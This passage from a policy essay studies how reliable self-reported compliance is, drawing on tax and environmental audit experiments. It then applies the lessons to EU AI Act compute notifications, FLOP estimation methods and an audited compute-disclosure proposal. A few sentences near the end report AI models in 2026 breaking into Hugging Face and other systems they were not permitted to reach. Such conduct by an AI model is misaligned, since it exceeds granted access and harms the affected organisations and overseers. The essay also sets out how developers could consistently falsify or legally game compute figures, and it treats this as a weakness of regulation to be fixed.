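People understate their income far less when someone else also reports it. American employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and employees report their wages with 99% accuracy. Taxpayers misreport about 55% of income that has little or no outside reporting, such as some rents, farm income and earnings from one-person businesses. *IRS Releases Updated Tax Gap Analysis*, from the budget research group CRFB, notes that earlier estimates showed the same pattern. One-person businesses alone understate their tax by about $80 billion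 a year, according to the GAO.

The 55% is a share of income, so it isn't a false-compliance rate. If 20 landlords each earn $10,000 in rent and declare $4,500, they misreport 55% of the income and all 20 returns are false. If 11 of them instead declare nothing and nine declare everything, they still misreport 55%, but only 11 returns are false. The figure also doesn't separate lies from mistakes, and landlords who do their own books have many chances to make mistakes.

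The estimates are also old. The projection for 2022 relies on audits of individual returns from 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to reflect later filing patterns. The IRS delayed an update planned for autumn 2025, and its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are. Johnson, who started a research programme that the IRS still runs, accepts that the method may need review but wants the agency to keep publishing estimates in the meantime. Without new figures, nobody can tell whether recent staffing changes at the IRS have made taxpayers less honest.

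### Unwilling or unable to cheat

The American figures don't prove that outside reporting keeps people honest, because landlords and farmers differ from employees in other ways, and people who are willing to cheat may choose work that lets them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, had better evidence from an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

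The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but a great deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared. If evasion were low because Danes were simply honest, they would have had little to add in either category.

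Third-party records may also improve accuracy by preventing mistakes. Denmark's tax authority fills in the figures it already has before the taxpayer sees the return, so someone who does nothing will usually declare that income correctly. Fear of getting caught may therefore explain only part of the difference in accuracy between income that third parties report and income that they don't.

Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports that an audit raised the income people declared the next year by about 1%, and calls the effect of the letters surprisingly small for such a strong threat. Most people had little undeclared income to add. Those with more may also have doubted that an auditor would find it, even if they expected an audit, since auditors can't always trace cash payments.

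Telle describes a Minnesota experiment in which high-income taxpayers who received a similar letter, warning that an audit was more likely, declared sharply less tax than those who received no warning. One possible reason is that a rich taxpayer with a good adviser expects to bargain with the auditor and treats the return as an opening offer.

An employer's wage record is hard to fake partly because wages reduce the employer's taxable profit, so it would usually lose money by reporting too little. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also third parties, but they lost clients by reporting the truth. The reliability of a third-party record therefore depends on the third party's incentive to keep it accurate. If an employer and a worker agree on cash payments and share the tax they save, there is no record. For AI, a cloud provider's bill most resembles a wage record, while a developer that owns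 its data centres is more like a landlord who keeps the accounts alone.

### The same form, filled in by the firm or by an official

Few environmental rules have an equivalent of the wage record. In 2007 Norway's environmental agency began systematically enforcing its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, including electronics and toys. It had a list of about 2,000 firms that imported such goods from Asia, but it knew little about how well they complied and could visit only about 50 a year. It therefore chose firms at random, with higher odds for those that might do more harm. Telle helped to set up the experiment and analysed the results.

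Between 2008 and 2010, the agency completed 534 audits. In 114 of them, an official visited the firm and filled in a form of about eight pages on the firm's knowledge of the rules, the substances in its products and its handling of waste. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. Agency staff then read all the forms and recorded whether each showed a violation.

Audits found at least one violation at 54% of the firms that officials visited, but at only 30% of the firms that audited themselves. Because the agency chose at random which firms to visit, the true rate should have been about the same in both groups. Telle writes that self-audits detected violations at 80% fewer firms, but a fall from 54% to 30% is a 44% reduction.

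These figures imply a false-compliance rate of roughly 34%. If 54 of every 100 self-auditing firms were in breach and only 30 admitted it, then 24 of the 70 declarations of compliance were false. Because the sample is so small, anything from about 20% to 50% would fit the data, and the true rate would be higher if the officials missed violations on their visits. The estimate happens to match the rate for Gujarat's old auditing system.

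Some of these firms probably misreported by mistake. Nobody had seriously enforced the rules before 2007, and some importers probably didn't know what was in their toys. An official and a manager may also notice different things when they go through the same form. The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the data can't show whether firms admitted minor violations and hid serious ones.

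### Why a warning of more audits did nothing

Before the first audits, the Norwegian agency also sent a randomly chosen group of importers a letter saying that it would audit more firms. The letter should have raised the firms' estimate of the detection probability p and so reduced violations. But the agency later found violations at 41% of the firms that got the letter and 33% of those that didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

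Telle suspects that the agency's penalties were the problem. When the agency finds a violation, it normally sends a warning with a deadline and punishes only firms that fail to respond. A firm that expects this faces almost no penalty for a first violation, so F is close to zero and raising p hardly changes pF. The firm also has little reason to learn the rules before an inspector visits. The chance of a visit was still only about 2% a year, based on 114 visits to about 2,000 firms over three years.

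Firms did improve after the agency audited them. It found violations at 26% of firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. The rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit and 12 points lower after a self-audit. Some of this improvement may be in the paperwork, because most audits in the data were self-audits, and a firm that has filled in the form once knows better which answers cause trouble. The estimate barely changed when Telle controlled for the type of follow-up audit, but this doesn't rule that out.

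An AI authority that let developers correct a first false certificate without a penalty would invite the same response. Kaplow and Shavell's lower penalty is for violators who confess before anyone checks. The Norwegian firms were given leniency after an official had found the violation, so they had no reason to report it themselves.

### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The economists who reformed Gujarat's pollution audits also tested whether the state's pollution board only needed to inspect more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 got one extra inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year on average. The board's own engineers and scientists did the extra inspections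 but could not choose which plants received them. The 481 plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479.

In the researchers' 2014 draft, plants with extra inspections were more than twice as likely to receive a citation for breaking the limits, but the board was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them. The published study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), found that the plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often than the others.

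The researchers attribute this to the random visits going to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it found more extreme violators. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. This suited the board because it reserved costly penalties for the worst polluters, and an extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit led to little more than a citation.

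Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections directed by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The estimate comes from simulating a model in which the board knows roughly how dirty each plant is and tries to reduce pollution as much as it can. The experiment only added random inspections to those the board was already choosing, so it did not test what would happen if the board lost that choice. But the many random visits it added had little effect, which makes the direction of the result believable.

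The board could target well because it had years of experience with these plants, yet the researchers still describe its information on their pollution as poor. A new authority checking compute declarations would have no past violations to learn from, so at first, targeting audits by suspicion might be hardly better than choosing at random.

### By lot or on suspicion

Suppose that 1,000 firms declare compliance and 50 of the declarations are false. The authority can check 100 firms, and a check always exposes a false declaration. If it picks the 100 firms at random, it will find about five false declarations. Now suppose that 200 of the firms show warning signs, such as a late filing or a suspiciously round number, and that 30 of those 200 made false declarations. If the authority picks its 100 firms at random from this group, it will find about 15.

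However, the authority would then find lies in 15% of its checks when the true rate is 5%. To correct this figure, it would need to know how much more often the suspicious firms lie, which it could learn only by checking the others too. The 20 liars who show no warning signs would also face no risk of being checked, and once firms worked out what the signs were, more liars would avoid showing them. Authorities usually derive such signs from frauds they have already caught, so a new kind of fraud can go unnoticed for years while the targeting seems to work well.

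An authority can target 80 of its 100 checks and choose the other 20 at random. It will then catch about 13 liars, instead of the 15 it would catch by targeting all 100, and every firm will have at least a 2% chance of a check. Twenty random checks are too few to measure much in one year, because finding one lie among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. After ten years there would be 200, enough for a useful estimate if firms' behaviour hadn't changed much. The IRS also uses the results of its random audits to improve the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits.

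The authority's goal determines which method should get more of the budget. Gujarat's board wanted less pollution, and it lost little by ignoring plants that were slightly over the limit. An authority that has to tell other countries or competing developers how reliable a set of certificates is needs to check some that look ordinary.

### How many checks are enough

Let f be the share of records that are false and d the probability that a check exposes a false record when it lands on one. A single random check then finds a false record with probability fd and finds nothing with probability 1 − fd. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

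1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

To be 95% sure of finding one, the authority needs roughly 3/(fd) checks. The table gives the exact numbers.

| Share of records that are false | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

The rarer lying is, the more random checks it takes to find a false declaration. Random checks work well for showing that a whole system of declarations is unreliable, as a little over 100 visits did in Norway, but they are a poor way to catch a single liar among a thousand honest firms.

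If each check misses half of the lies, the authority needs twice as many checks, and if it misses four-fifths, five times as many. Missed lies also make a clean result weaker evidence. If an authority makes 59 checks and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the records are false, but only if a check always catches a false record (d = 1). If d is 0.5, it can rule out only rates above 10%. The authority may not know d, and it can't tell from a clean result alone whether the records are honest or the audit was weak.

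IRS auditors also miss some underreporting, so the agency uses a statistical technique to add it to its estimate, according to the GAO. The addition seems to be large. Telle, citing Kleven and colleagues, puts the evasion that auditors found at about 4% of tax in the United States and 2.8% in Denmark. The $539 billion of underreporting in the American projection for 2022 is almost 12% of all tax owed. These numbers cover different years and different taxes, so the adjustment doesn't explain the whole difference, but the official figure depends a good deal on what the IRS assumes its auditors missed.

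The authority can measure d by planting false records that the auditors don't know about and counting how many they find, or by sending a second team to repeat some of the audits, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Spending more on each audit can be better value than doing more audits. If a thorough audit costs twice as much as a quick one but raises d from 0.2 to 0.8, the authority gets the same assurance for about half the money.

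The formula assumes that there are many more records than checks, which holds for tax returns but not for the largest training runs. One projection is that there will be about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027. If one of 30 declarations were false, an authority that examined 15 of them would have only a 50% chance of finding it, even with perfect checks. It would need to examine 29 to be 95% sure of finding it, so it might as well examine all 30.

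Sampling is more useful for the thousands of records behind a single declaration. A cluster runs for 8,760 hours a year, and a hidden run that occupied it for three weeks would take up 504 of them, or 5.8%. If the authority could pick hours at random and reliably establish what the cluster had been doing in each, checking about 50 would give it a 95% chance of finding the hidden run. If it could detect a false log only half the time, it would need to check about 100. The developer would have to hand over its records before the draw, as it would when an examiner repeats a stretch of training.

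### Records that nobody filed

Random audits can find false records only in the population they sample. People who file no tax return don't appear in a random sample of returns, so the IRS uses other data to estimate the $63 billion they owe. The returns it does receive also cover some areas better than others, and Johnson has asked for better coverage of foreign taxpayers and complicated partnerships.

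Norway's agency took its list of importers from the customs service. Telle notes in a footnote that this left out anyone who smuggled goods. Smugglers seem more likely than registered importers to bring in toys with illegal chemicals, so the violation rate for all imports could be higher than the 54% officials found.

The customs list was still much better than a list of firms that had volunteered information. An importer couldn't get off the list by ignoring the agency's letters, and the agency could see which firms hadn't returned their self-audit and pursue them. It audited 31 of those firms the following year and found that they were about as likely to be in breach as firms it hadn't selected before. In that case, failing to return the self-audit didn't indicate a breach, but the agency could learn this only because it had a list that the firms hadn't compiled themselves.

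By contrast, developers would write the list of declared training runs themselves. To look for undeclared runs, an authority would have to sample from lists that others keep, such as records of chip deliveries or large electricity customers. The 50 random hours would expose a hidden run only if its cluster was on such a list.

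## The EU AI Act: developers report their own compute

To find hidden training runs, an authority first needs to know which runs developers have declared. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to declare their largest models, and it is the main self-reporting rule for training compute now in force. It sets a compute threshold rather than a cap, so a developer that crosses it takes on extra safety duties but may still sell the model.

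### Two weeks to notify

The Act presumes that a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, such as a serious danger to public health or security. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notice, the developer can argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones and poses no such risk, but the extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

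The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a developer "knows" that its model will reach the threshold. Developers reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts and to notify it if the estimate reaches the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep counting, because later training adds to the same model's total. For example, a developer might plan a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and decide six months later to add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The two-week notification period begins when the developer can foresee this, which is probably the day it decides to do the fine-tuning.

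*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how much a developer knows at each stage before training. Three to twelve months ahead, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have but only the rough design of the model. In the last two weeks, it has settled the design and committed the chips, and the researchers recommend notification at that point. Developers would have two weeks to send the notice, so the Commission could receive it after training has begun. The Commission would still have time to prepare an evaluation, but it couldn't stop the run from starting.

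The notice can be short. The developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and describes how it made it. The Commission doesn't list training logs among the notice's contents.

A developer may not have to report a model that it trains only for research, because the Act's definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the OpenAI models that broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026 were in internal testing, so it is unclear whether the duties applied to them. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer also places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others. Even so, the Commission's list of notified models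 can leave out large training runs.

### What the developer has to count

Developers must generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that they keep private. They must also count the compute used to generate data they discard. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

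A developer could easily get this wrong by accident. Suppose the main run took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating all the samples took another 5 × 10²⁴. The correct total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. An engineer who counted only the compute for the tenth of the samples that the developer kept would get 6.5 × 10²⁴ and conclude that no notice was necessary.

The Commission also lets developers leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

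Each exclusion has a sensible reason. Public synthetic data, for example, can be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But the exclusions let developers game the rules legally. A developer could train a parent model with 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it for research, and sell a smaller model that learned from it. If the smaller model's own total stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer might not have to notify the Commission about either model. The Commission could still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would have to find out about the model first.

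A developer's compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly estimates just under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may therefore have used up to 1.3 × 10²⁵. Missing a few models slightly above a threshold does little harm, but under a cap, the same margin would let developers exceed the limit by 30% unless the law required their estimates to stay about 23% below it.

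### Two ways to calculate the total

The first method starts from the model. Let P be the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes during training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total compute C is therefore roughly

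C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an older model, released in 2024, but Meta published the numbers needed to calculate its training compute. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold.

This formula omits some of the computation used to relate the words in a text to one another, which grows with the text's length. About 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues calculated Llama's training compute in more detail and got 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple formula was only about 6% too low.

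The second method starts from the hardware. If N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the top speed of each chip and U its utilisation (the share of that speed it achieves on average), then

C = N × L × H × U.

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, so N × L is about 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. On Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips, this would be about 78 days of continuous training. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format. Meta put utilisation at 38 to 43%, so 40% is a reasonable middle value. Multiplying these figures gives (1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

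| Method | Main inputs for Llama 3.1 405B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed formula | The same, plus the length of the texts | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware | 30.84 million chip-hours, 989 trillion operations a second, 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

The highest result is about 16% above the lowest, although all the inputs come from the same company and describe the same model. Some of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, since a range of 38 to 43% gives results from 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵. Every result is far above the EU threshold, so the choice of method wouldn't change Meta's duties, but it could change a developer's duties for a model close to the threshold.

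Mistakes are easier to make with other models. Some use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the first formula should include only that fraction. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, an engineer who entered the full trillion would overstate the total twentyfold. In the second formula, the correct chip speed depends on the number format. Chips typically run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed could report half the true total.

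### When both figures come from the developer

A regulator can ask for both calculations and compare them. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both, but the Commission lets developers choose their method. If the two methods give 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that considers the lower one accurate can use it and send no notice. Companies can similarly choose among approved methods for calculating their carbon emissions.

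Erben and colleagues also suggested combining the two results with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls closer to the smaller number. This wouldn't fully solve the problem. For example, the harmonic mean of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ is 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over it.

Comparing the figures works well for finding large mistakes, such as a twentyfold error over parameters, but it is a weak test for smaller ones because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. Llama's total is less than five times the threshold on any of the methods, so a developer could falsify one of its two figures to bring a run of that size under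 the threshold without producing such a gap.

A developer that falsifies both figures consistently will produce almost no gap. Suppose Meta had claimed 4.1 trillion tokens and 7 million chip-hours for Llama. The first formula would give 9.96 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second 9.97 × 10²⁴, both just below the threshold and about a quarter of the true total. The American inspectors who recalculated power plants' monitor tests had the same difficulty.

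Energy use could provide a third estimate. The Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request this along with the training time and the model's design. The developer supplies these figures too, but the Commission could compare the energy figure with the electricity company's bills.

### Records that the developer doesn't control

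Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. To bill customers and keep the machines running, these companies record how many chips each customer used and for how long, and how the chips were connected. A regulator could use these records to calculate the most compute a customer could have used for training.

The records show less about what the chips were doing. Programs can tell AI training from other work by signs such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such programs have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise a training run as something else. The programs are also less accurate when a customer splits the run across several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of it.

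Jurisdiction is a bigger problem for the EU. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would need help from other governments, above all the United States, or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the declared compute. This could make honest developers' declarations more credible, and the Commission could look more closely at developers that declined.

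The Commission can also roughly estimate training compute from a finished model's test scores. A model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as its training compute rises, and models that predict text better usually score better on other tests. This method requires access to the model, but no logs or other cooperation from the developer. It can expose an undeclared training run if the developer releases the resulting model.

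But such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five, because some improvements that developers make after pre-training help a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A developer with better data or methods will also seem to have used more compute than it did. High scores are a good reason to ask a developer for its logs, but they can't prove that it lied.

### The Commission's powers

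The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, test models, require safety measures, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, giving inaccurate information in reply to a request can also lead to a fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance.

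A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Even if the detection probability p were only 0.1, the expected fine would be €60 million, which may well be more than the developer would save by skipping the extra evaluations and reports. But if hiding a run above a cap were worth €200 million to the developer, p would have to exceed one third for the expected fine to be larger than the gain.

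A percentage of turnover is a poor measure of what a young AI company can gain. A developer that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would face a maximum fine of €15 million.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and says the Office may use its formal powers where dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogues are well suited to correcting honest errors, which are likely while the counting rules are new, but less suited to deterring lies. Norway's environmental agency also began with warnings, which gave importers little reason to comply before an inspector came.

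### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. More than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). The Commission has not published the full list of recipients.

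In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where in the EU they had done harm (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

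None of these accounts mentions a fine or a dispute over a declared compute figure. Three months is too short for their absence to reveal much, since American export investigations generally take four to five years. The Commission hasn't published the notifications, so outsiders can't compare them with their own estimates of which models exceed the threshold.

In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell say that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, which would fill the most obvious gap in the present system. The Commission can already demand the records it would need for a check, but a developer that invented its figures could also invent the records.

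### American rules and the White House accord

Developers in California and New York also work out for themselves whether they have crossed a compute threshold. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and, like the EU, counts later training toward it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is broadly similar. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that undercounts its compute may wrongly conclude that neither law covers it.

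A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which are harder to hide than training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, but notes that nobody tested whether developers would report accurately if they had a reason to lie. Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

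On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and give oversight to an independent committee of its board.

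These layers look much like the ones listed companies use for their accounts. But executives who sign false accounts can go to prison, and a public board inspects the auditors. The accord is voluntary, names no penalty and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord mentions that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. If they did, the signatories would already have audit teams, so a later compute certificate would be cheaper to introduce.

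### How developers have kept earlier promises

No one has measured how accurately developers report their compute. Most don't publish it, and no authority has re-measured a sample of their figures, so nobody can calculate a false-compliance rate. Their record on other safety commitments is the nearest substitute.

In 2023 the leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on securing model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

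A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. The study therefore measured disclosure better than conduct. But a compute rule also depends on disclosure, and without a legal duty to disclose, many of these companies published too little for anyone to tell whether they had kept their promises.

In an earlier promise about compute itself, OpenAI said in July 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI had not said exactly how it would count the 20% or spread it over the four years, and no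 outsider had access to the records. A promise about compute is therefore hard to check, even after it becomes controversial, unless it specifies how to count the compute and gives someone access to the logs.

Incidents in 2026 give more recent evidence of how openly developers report bad news. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models got into systems they weren't supposed to reach, which suggests that the companies did not feel free to hide everything. But disclosure was sometimes slow. OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face break-in more than a month afterwards. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

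There is also some evidence that warnings inside OpenAI either did not reach the people who could act on them or did not persuade them to act. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. 虎嗅网 says that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. The reliability of a compute certificate will also depend on whether the company listens to its engineers.

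Most of this evidence is about voluntary promises with no penalty for breaking them, so developers may well be more careful with a legal declaration. But a cap on compute would also give them more reason to lie.

### Whether compute is the right thing to count

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor way to regulate AI, even if developers report their compute accurately. Erben and colleagues describe her main objections and reply to them.

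Hooker's most important objection is that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to what a model can do, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Better data and training techniques can improve a model without adding much to its total training compute. Erben and colleagues accept this, but note that the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact. They see the threshold as a way to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention, and recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current one catches too many older models.

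That is a good answer for a threshold, which only determines whom to examine first, because the Commission can classify a missed model later. It would be a weaker answer for a cap, since a developer whose model reached dangerous abilities below the limit would have broken no rule. A legislator could lower the cap as training methods improved, but Erben and colleagues regard lowering even a threshold as a last resort, because it would then cover many older models.

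Hooker also called the chosen numbers arbitrary and said that fixed ones would soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues largely agree, and want a permanent body of experts to keep the threshold under review. The Act allows the Commission to change the number but doesn't set a schedule. Frequent changes would make self-certification harder, because a developer planning a run would be less sure which limit it would have to certify.

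Another objection is that the rules don't specify how to count compute for newer designs and number formats. Erben and colleagues reply that the hardware method gives a consistent figure whatever the model's design. This is only partly convincing, because the chip's top speed depends on the number format, which the developer has to report correctly. The Commission's guidelines, published the same month the researchers were finishing their study, have since settled several of these questions, for example by counting all operations equally in any format. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. A developer that undercounted could argue in court that it had read the law differently, and the Commission would have to show that this was more than an honest mistake.

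## A proposal for audited compute disclosures

The EU asks a developer for one compute figure per model, and the developer supplies all the evidence for it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that developers account for all of their computing instead, and that a third-party auditor check the account. Lifland (2026) gave the reasons in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Larsen and Dean published a procedure a week later.

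The proposal is meant to help developers slow down together. By July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), this is why the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down.

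### From a log to a published share

Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips and how many GPU-hours it used (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). For a research job, the log would record its owner, when it ran, the type of chip, the code and data it used, and any jobs it started. When a model answers a customer, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange is later used for training.

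The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have people and AI systems work together to sort the jobs by purpose. "Capabilities" research includes any work that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The company would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle.

Finally, it would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The table shows Larsen and Dean's invented example of a company before and after a slowdown. The "about 1%" is the difference between two of their figures.

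| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts as capabilities work, so the company's total falls from 66% to 20%.

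Each report would explain the company's methods, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category had really gone to capabilities research, 30 draws would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If it were a hundredth, the chance would be 26% per report, but more than 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports. These figures assume that the company describes its projects honestly and can't influence the draw.

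Lifland explains that the auditor must check both that the computers it can see did what the company declared and that the company has no others. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety work did not allow either check.

### A company's share or one training run

Larsen and Dean would cap capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute. A company with a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed performs about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and 15% of that is 1.9 × 10²⁷. The company could use all of that to train one model and stay within the share cap, but the run would be almost 19 times as large as a 10²⁶ FLOP cap on single runs would allow. Under the run cap alone, it could use 66% of its compute for capabilities work, which is enough for about 80 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

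A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also allows more of that work as the company buys chips. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4, but a company that later owned 4.4 times as many chips could use as much compute for capabilities as it did before the cut.

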